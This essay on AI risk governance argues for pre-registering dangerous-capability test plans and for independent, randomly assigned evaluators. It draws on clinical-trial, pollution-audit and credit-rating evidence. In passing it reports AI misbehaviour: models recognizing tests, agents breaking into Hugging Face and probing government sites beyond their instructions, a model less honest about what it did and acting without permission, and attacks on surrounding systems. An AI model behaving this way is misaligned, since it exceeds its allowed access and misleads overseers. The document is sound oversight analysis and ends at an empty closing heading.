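Because elicitation is easy to leave vague, the plan should list the tools, prompts, extra training, computing budget and working days that Heron will get, and say when the evaluators may stop. A rule such as "stop when three more days of work have brought no improvement" depends on Heron's performance, while "stop after nine days" depends only on the calendar. The evaluators also need to decide what they will do if Heron seems to recognize that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly recognize this, and that evaluators then have to guess how the model would behave outside the test.

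The number of trials determines which success rates the test can rule out. Suppose Heron fails 20 times out of 20. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139). So at 95% confidence, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%. Sixty failures out of 60 lower that limit to about 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 straight failures. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) This assumes that the trials are independent. If a broken tool caused all 60 failures, they provide little more evidence than one failure would.

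Mixed results need their own rule because they make it easiest to reach a preferred conclusion. For example, Heron might do badly on the capture-the-flag tasks and still take over the network. A sensible rule is that success on any fair test counts as reaching the threshold, and that an unclear result does too until better tests settle it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated unclear results in roughly this way. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the same kind of decision about a model called Astra.

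Finally, the plan should name who may change any part of it, and that person should not be someone who has promised investors a launch date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

Some test plans contain details that would help an attacker, so a company may not want to publish them. It can instead publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file, and show the file to an auditor later. If anyone has changed even one word, the file's hash will no longer match the published one.

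### What happened when scientists had to commit in advance

Medicine has tried this for longer than AI has. Researchers register a clinical trial by entering its main outcome in a public database, ideally before they enroll any patients. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), examines how the results of large heart trials changed once registration became mandatory. It covers all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

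A before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused all of this huge drop. Ordinary heart care improved greatly over those decades, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some other explanations, because the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results.

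The paper's best evidence for registration comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the one they had registered. Without a registered outcome, those researchers could have claimed that the better-looking measure was the trial's main outcome all along, and the later success rate might then have looked much like the earlier one.

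Psychology has a stricter version of this practice, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the question and the method before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish whatever they find. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

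Researchers chose their own format, so some of that gap may come from who chose registered reports and why. Many of the 71 registered reports repeated earlier studies, which researchers often do because they doubt the original result. But even among those that tested new ideas, only about half found support. The format also removes two sources of bias, researchers' freedom to pick an analysis and journals' preference for positive results, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

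Choosing an analysis after seeing the results can do a lot of damage even when each step is honest. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to analyze Heron's results, which differ, for example, in whether they count partial takeovers or drop runs in which a tool crashed. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of producing a reassuring result, an executive who sees all five before choosing has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that is reassuring, compared with 20% if the analysis is chosen in advance. Analyses of the same runs aren't fully independent, so the real figure would usually be between 20% and 67%.

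Someone also has to check the reported results against the registered plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes registered or planned for those trials, and found only nine trials without discrepancies. They wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published fewer than half of the letters.

Sloppy work tends to hide effects. That is a problem for a researcher testing a drug, who usually hopes to find an effect, but it helps an AI company, which usually hopes to find no dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore register a weak test, follow the plan exactly and still get the result it wanted.

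This problem also arises in medical trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Researchers have to show that such a trial could have detected a difference if one existed. Heron's evaluators could do the same by planting a weakness they know the model can exploit, or by running the test on an older model that has already shown the capability. If the older model also fails, the test is probably broken.

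### Weak elicitation and short schedules

In 2024 researchers at Google's Project Zero showed how much elicitation can change test scores. Leading models had done badly on a set of hacking tests published by Meta. The Google team gave models the tools a human researcher would use, such as a debugger, as well as room to reason and repeated attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group. Anyone who had relied on the first scores would have concluded that the models could barely exploit a software flaw.

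Good elicitation takes time. If one attack on Heron's simulated network takes six hours and the evaluators have only one copy of the network, they can make 36 attempts in nine days. If all 36 fail, they can rule out only success rates above about 8%. Sixty attempts would take 15 days, not counting any time spent improving Heron's tools.

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One person said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to finish them, but that the company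 was rethinking how it did them.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with an upcoming major model, after allowing six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI denied compromising on safety, saying that automation had made its tests faster and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. Automation is a fair answer for grading, but it does less to speed up the slow work of finding out what a model can do with better tools.

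By the summer of 2026, testers across the field were under strain. Some told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, often through a shared connection that capped their use. Hard tests had also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a benchmark made of serious, unpublished software flaws. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

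The Axios article doesn't include a reply from the companies about testing time. But in September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which would help if it began early enough.

SecureBio had a tight schedule for testing GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The preliminary findings still led OpenAI to supply a new version, which refused every request on the test where the earlier version had rarely refused. A retest on the same questions is weaker evidence than a retest on fresh ones, because the developer knows by then what to fix, so testers should plan to keep some questions for the retest.

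### How company thresholds have changed

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, set safety levels for its models and committed the company to pausing training if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. It also required new tests at least every three months. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

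In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. The old standard may have been unrealistic, because keeping out a determined and skilled employee is very hard. But Anthropic had known about that difficulty for a long time, and it changed the standard just before it would have had to meet it.

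The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief science officer told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also added regular public risk reports.

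OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for minimizing them. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category, arguing that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also dropped a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models, which bears directly on elicitation.

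The most disputed addition was a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The comparison is a little unfair, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new ratings describe what the model can do without them. Even so, OpenAI's commitment has an exception that depends on what another company does.

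In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about the meaning of a rule that OpenAI had not changed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. The Midas Project complained that the release broke California's new AI safety law, because OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a High model acting on its own and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

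OpenAI may well have intended this reading of the rule from the start. But it published the interpretation when it released the model, and the interpretation permitted the release. If the company had written down its reading before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about.

### The "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability had its first real test in August 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, says this threshold "sounds extremely high".

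OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes some of the slowdown to an earlier incident. In July, during a safety test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned run.

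The firm determination followed on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

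OpenAI kept to its threshold. It had published the wording more than a year earlier and didn't soften it when its own flagship came close. It accepted some commercial cost, limiting access to the strongest cyber functions and warning that the new monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. It also didn't use the clause about rivals to justify the release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. The framework allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI had committed to much less in advance on this point. The 2025 critique had already argued that the level of assurance required was very unclear. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, and other safeguards back up the refusals.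 But OpenAI had not set a pass mark in advance, so it might have accepted 85% too.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a hard assigned task. Astra's predecessor tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on how many tests were run. If there were 20, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, but if there were 500, it could be no higher than about 0.6%.

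### What OpenAI stopped in September 2026

News reports that month described two different decisions, neither about the Critical threshold. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that act on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they found access keys for Education Department data, and in another they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that within hours OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second such halt in three months. OpenAI resumed in October after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

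The other decision came on September 28 and concerned a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company was dropping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the Critical rating, stayed on sale.

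The decision is good evidence that researchers' concerns can stop a launch that already has a date. It is weaker evidence for committing to a threshold in advance. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI had not published the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a threshold set in advance or managers made a judgment at the end. The timing was also convenient, since AI executives were due at the White House the next day and the industry was under pressure to show restraint, though that doesn't make the decision wrong. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight and a way to establish how the company had made the decision.

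The next Astra, GPT-6.2, came out on November 17 with a Critical rating for cyber capability and High ratings for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with it, separates the tests that informed each rating from "additional informational assessments". This separation is useful, provided the evaluators sort the tests before they see the scores.

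### Telling revision from retreat

Some thresholds ought to change, and companies should not keep their 2023 rules just to be consistent. They wrote the first thresholds before any model came near them, and they guessed wrong about some of the dangers. Tests also become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. Many safeguards were designed for what happens after a release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a capable and badly behaved model would already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI extended its monitoring after finding that it had not covered every such run.

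A company can separate this kind of learning from backing down by setting a cutoff on the day evaluators run the first scored test on a model. The company judges that model by the rules in force that day, and any looser rule applies only from the next model onward. Stricter rules can apply at once, but the company should record them too, because an evaluator who wants an alarming result could get one by tightening the test.

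If a test turns out to be faulty halfway through, the evaluators fix it and report the results on both versions. OpenAI did roughly this when it reported GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench alongside its results on newer security flaws. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests after the model went on sale. OpenAI (2026) noted this in the change log of the model's safety document and added the results on the new versions.

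Whoever proposes a change should also give a reason that would hold whatever the model had scored. "The model has seen the answers" is an acceptable reason, but "a competitor has launched" is not, because a competitor's launch isn't evidence of what Heron can do. It may be a reason to accept more risk, but executives should then defend it openly as part of the release decision. Somebody with no stake in the launch should approve the change, and the company should publish it before the launch. California's law requires a justification for any material change to a framework, but it is weaker on timing because it allows 30 days for publication, by which time the model may be on sale.

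By these standards, Anthropic's May 2025 security change came too late to apply to Claude Opus 4, even if it was sensible. OpenAI's clause about rivals is a rule for accepting risk, and OpenAI should label it as one. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have reported that the model required the extra safeguards under one reading of the framework but not under the other, and then explained why it chose the second reading.

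OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework again, to cover training as well as deployment and to fit the abilities of future models. Adding rules for training while keeping the cyber threshold that Astra crossed would be an ordinary revision. But if OpenAI raises the threshold so that Astra no longer crosses it, it should publish Astra's rating under the old definition alongside its rating under the new one.

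## Choosing and paying outside evaluators

Heron's maker could write an excellent test plan and then hire the most agreeable evaluator to carry it out. It could do this without anyone saying anything improper, just by rehiring whoever was easy to work with last time.

A developer that brings in outside evaluators usually chooses and pays them. It also decides what they see, which may be only the finished model over an internet connection, or may include training records, internal monitoring and conversations with staff. Often it can end the arrangement at any time. Few companies would offer a bonus for a "not reached" finding, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year has much the same incentive. Refusing payment doesn't fully remove that incentive, because an evaluation group's standing depends on seeing the newest models early, which makes being invited back valuable.

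Nobody has run an experiment on how these choices affect AI evaluations. Economists have run a very good one on pollution auditors.

### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has for decades required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

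Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was flat, fixed in advance, and high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers then did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

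The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59% according to independent measurements. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. In response, plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The reduction was modest, but the pollution limits and penalties had stayed the same.

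Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the trial's success didn't come from selecting auditors who were more honest.

The parts of the package are hard to separate, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose keeping a client is worth V to an auditor, a back-check happens with probability q, and an auditor caught lying loses L. The auditor gains by lying to keep the client whenever V is greater than qL. With back-checks on 20% of readings, the penalty has to be more than five times the value of the client before honesty is the better choice. Random assignment reduces V to almost nothing, because the plant has no say in who comes next year, and then even a small penalty is enough. But under random assignment alone, an auditor on a flat fee could invent readings without visiting the plant, so back-checks are still needed.

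Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The higher fee may have mattered a lot, since an auditor can't do honest work for less than the measurements cost. The accuracy bonus was added a year after the other changes, but comparing one year with the next gives much weaker evidence than comparing randomly chosen groups. The state adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

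Gujarat's regulator also had a legal limit, set in milligrams, and an instrument for checking compliance, both of which AI evaluators mostly lack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. This objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a second team can repeat Heron's attack on the simulated network and compare its results with the first team's, much as the engineers in Gujarat went back up the chimney.

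### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In the years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's during those years. After Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came where the agency could expect larger fees or where the issuer was weaker, the cases in which it had the strongest incentive to inflate its ratings.

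The effect was much more expensive in the 2000s, when agencies rated bundles of debt that banks had cut into safer and riskier slices. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) studied 916 of these deals and found that one leading agency had often adjusted its own model's results to make the top-rated (AAA) slice bigger. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's default-rate standard for the next rating down. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

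Fees can't explain all of that, since many people with no fees at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Having investors pay would create its own conflict, because investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded. More competition doesn't seem to help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. If Heron's maker can choose among ten evaluators instead of two, it has a better chance of finding a lenient one.

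In medicine the bias is smaller but better measured. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favorable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did somewhat better on blinding.

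*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Stephan Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies sponsored 33 of them, and in 90% of those the sponsor's drug came out ahead. The drugs can't all be better than each other, but every trial can still report its own data honestly, because a sponsor can favor its drug by choosing the rival drug's dose or the way improvement is measured.

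Companies may also pay mainly for trials they have good reason to expect to succeed, which would explain part of the gap. In the government-funded heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied, company sponsorship made no difference, perhaps because no company controlled the trials alone. An AI developer gets some of the same benefit by letting outsiders design their own tests, whoever pays for them.

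### The September pledges

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely and shortly before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The exercise revealed several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

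The September promises of employee-like access came from the companies' chief executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the access would be ongoing and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations soon tried to define what such promises should mean in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie any reward to their findings. It asks for several evaluation organizations at each company, access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. It also asks for funding that would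 continue after an unflattering report, but does not say where the money should come from. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation groups, so they would benefit from some of these conditions, though the conditions would also restrict their own business.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as one way to turn such conditions into set terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, were early adopters. A standard like this makes arrangements easier to compare, though a developer can still refuse the terms.

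On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR would get employee-like access and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also serve as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment, desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require some redactions.

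Accenture is an odd choice by the forum's standard, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. That looks very much like other significant business.

METR started work before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and went through internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and used most of them to analyze data.

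METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning level that the company's rules set for AI that speeds up AI research, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

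### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, and they vary a lot:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
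| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no fee |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI pays the computing costs and must approve each team member. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what it received. Transluce can take disputes past its contacts to executives, and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says that none of this amounts to employee-like access. It will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under.

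This reporting of refusals is a cheap and rather good safeguard. OpenAI can still keep a door closed, but readers will know which door.

The two companies' promises sounded alike in September, but critics soon noticed the difference. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,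 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four evaluators were good picks but that their access fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A firm that reports mainly to its client's staff, and that the client has reportedly tried to buy, is closer to a consultant than an auditor, though Goodfire's researchers may well do excellent work and OpenAI's models may be safer for it.

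OpenAI also helped set the questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company had published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for how they should work. The pilots concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, which are reasonable priorities after the Hugging Face break-in. They don't test whether a model like Heron has reached a cyber threshold, so OpenAI still relies on its own tests and more conventional outside ones to decide that.

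### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

The most thorough criticism of these arrangements, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), came out on September 16, a few days after the pledges. Gyges concludes firmly that METR is not a meaningful check.

Gyges first considers friendships between evaluators and lab staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Accountants can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic.

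METR turns down cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges notes are those companies' main product. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a program at RAND, a research organization, and that program got its money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits there is no proof.

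METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges, who calls METR's arrangement with Anthropic a "fig leaf", thinks only a fraction of those 35 work on evaluations. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't throw out its government examiner.

Some of this is overstated. Gyges shows that METR has ties to Anthropic, but not that those ties have changed a finding, and the tokens METR spends studying Anthropic's models are more an expense of the work than a gift. The point about staffing is stronger, because two and a half people for eleven weeks is about 27 weeks of one person's time, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. The point about power seems to me undeniable on the terms announced so far.

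Few groups without ties to AI companies could do these evaluations. An ordinary auditor wouldn't know which training records to ask for, and most people who would know learned it at AI companies or from friends who work there. This shortage is a good reason to accept some ties for now and to train more evaluators quickly, but it doesn't make the existing evaluators more independent.

Disclosing ties is a weaker protection than it sounds, though METR's defenders can cite its disclosures and Gyges praises its candor. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins and rewarded some advisers when the people they advised guessed high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict exaggerated more than those who didn't, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. Recusal is stricter. Apollo Research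 keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organization from working on its evaluation, but this rule doesn't cover friendships.

The best reply is that evaluators can learn things inside a company that they can't learn from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case with the Hugging Face break-in, which no test of a finished model could have caught. Similarly, METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March gave it access to the monitoring system, which someone testing only the public version of Claude would never have seen. But long familiarity with a company may make evaluators better at finding problems and worse at reporting them bluntly. Even government bank examiners have this trouble. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for its president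 and found that the staff were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

METR's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it criticized the reasoning in several places and doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough. In the November review, METR again agreed about the risk but disagreed about the warning level. An honest evaluator would write such reviews if Anthropic were mostly right, but a friendly one might also write them, limiting its criticism to details. METR's ties to Anthropic could also bias it toward alarm, since a finding that AI progress has doubled in speed fits Amodei's public case for slowing down.

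Anthropic could help settle this by giving the same records to a second team with no friends at the company and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusions. As a cheaper option, Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

### What the new laws require

Three sets of rules now deal with outside evaluators, and all of them use the word "independent".

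Illinois has the firmest requirement in its law SB 315, under which large developers must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. But the audit covers compliance with the law, which largely requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could truthfully report that Heron's maker had fully followed its framework, even if the framework set the cyber threshold far too high.

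Kalkar and colleagues write that California's SB 813 lets organizations earn an official state designation as evaluators by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use a designated evaluator, but the designation may still become valuable if insurers or large customers start to ask for it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. Each company appoints its own evaluator. It can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches properly and can't find anyone qualified.

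Gujarat's old system had already combined compulsory audits, as in Illinois, with officially certified auditors, as in California, and those auditors passed most of the plants that were breaking the law. Compulsory audits do solve one problem with the voluntary pledges, because a developer can't cancel the audit in a bad year. But auditors still know that the developer can replace them.

The pledges adopt a different part of the Gujarat reforms, in that METR takes no fee from Anthropic and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. This is an improvement on the old Gujarat system and on the rating agencies. But the developer still chose the evaluator, controls its access, and in Transluce's case approved the individual staff. As announced, neither arrangement has a second team repeat a random share of the work. OpenAI's pilots together come a little closer to that, since METR and Apollo will both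 look for misbehavior during training and might contradict each other. SecureBio, which works for both companies, was not randomly assigned to them either.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring an assessment every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. Licensing and frequent assessments would help, but unless someone other than the developer assigns the assessor, the assessor would have a reason to please the developer in order to be rehired, and rehiring would come up twice as often as with annual assessments.

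### Paying from a common fund

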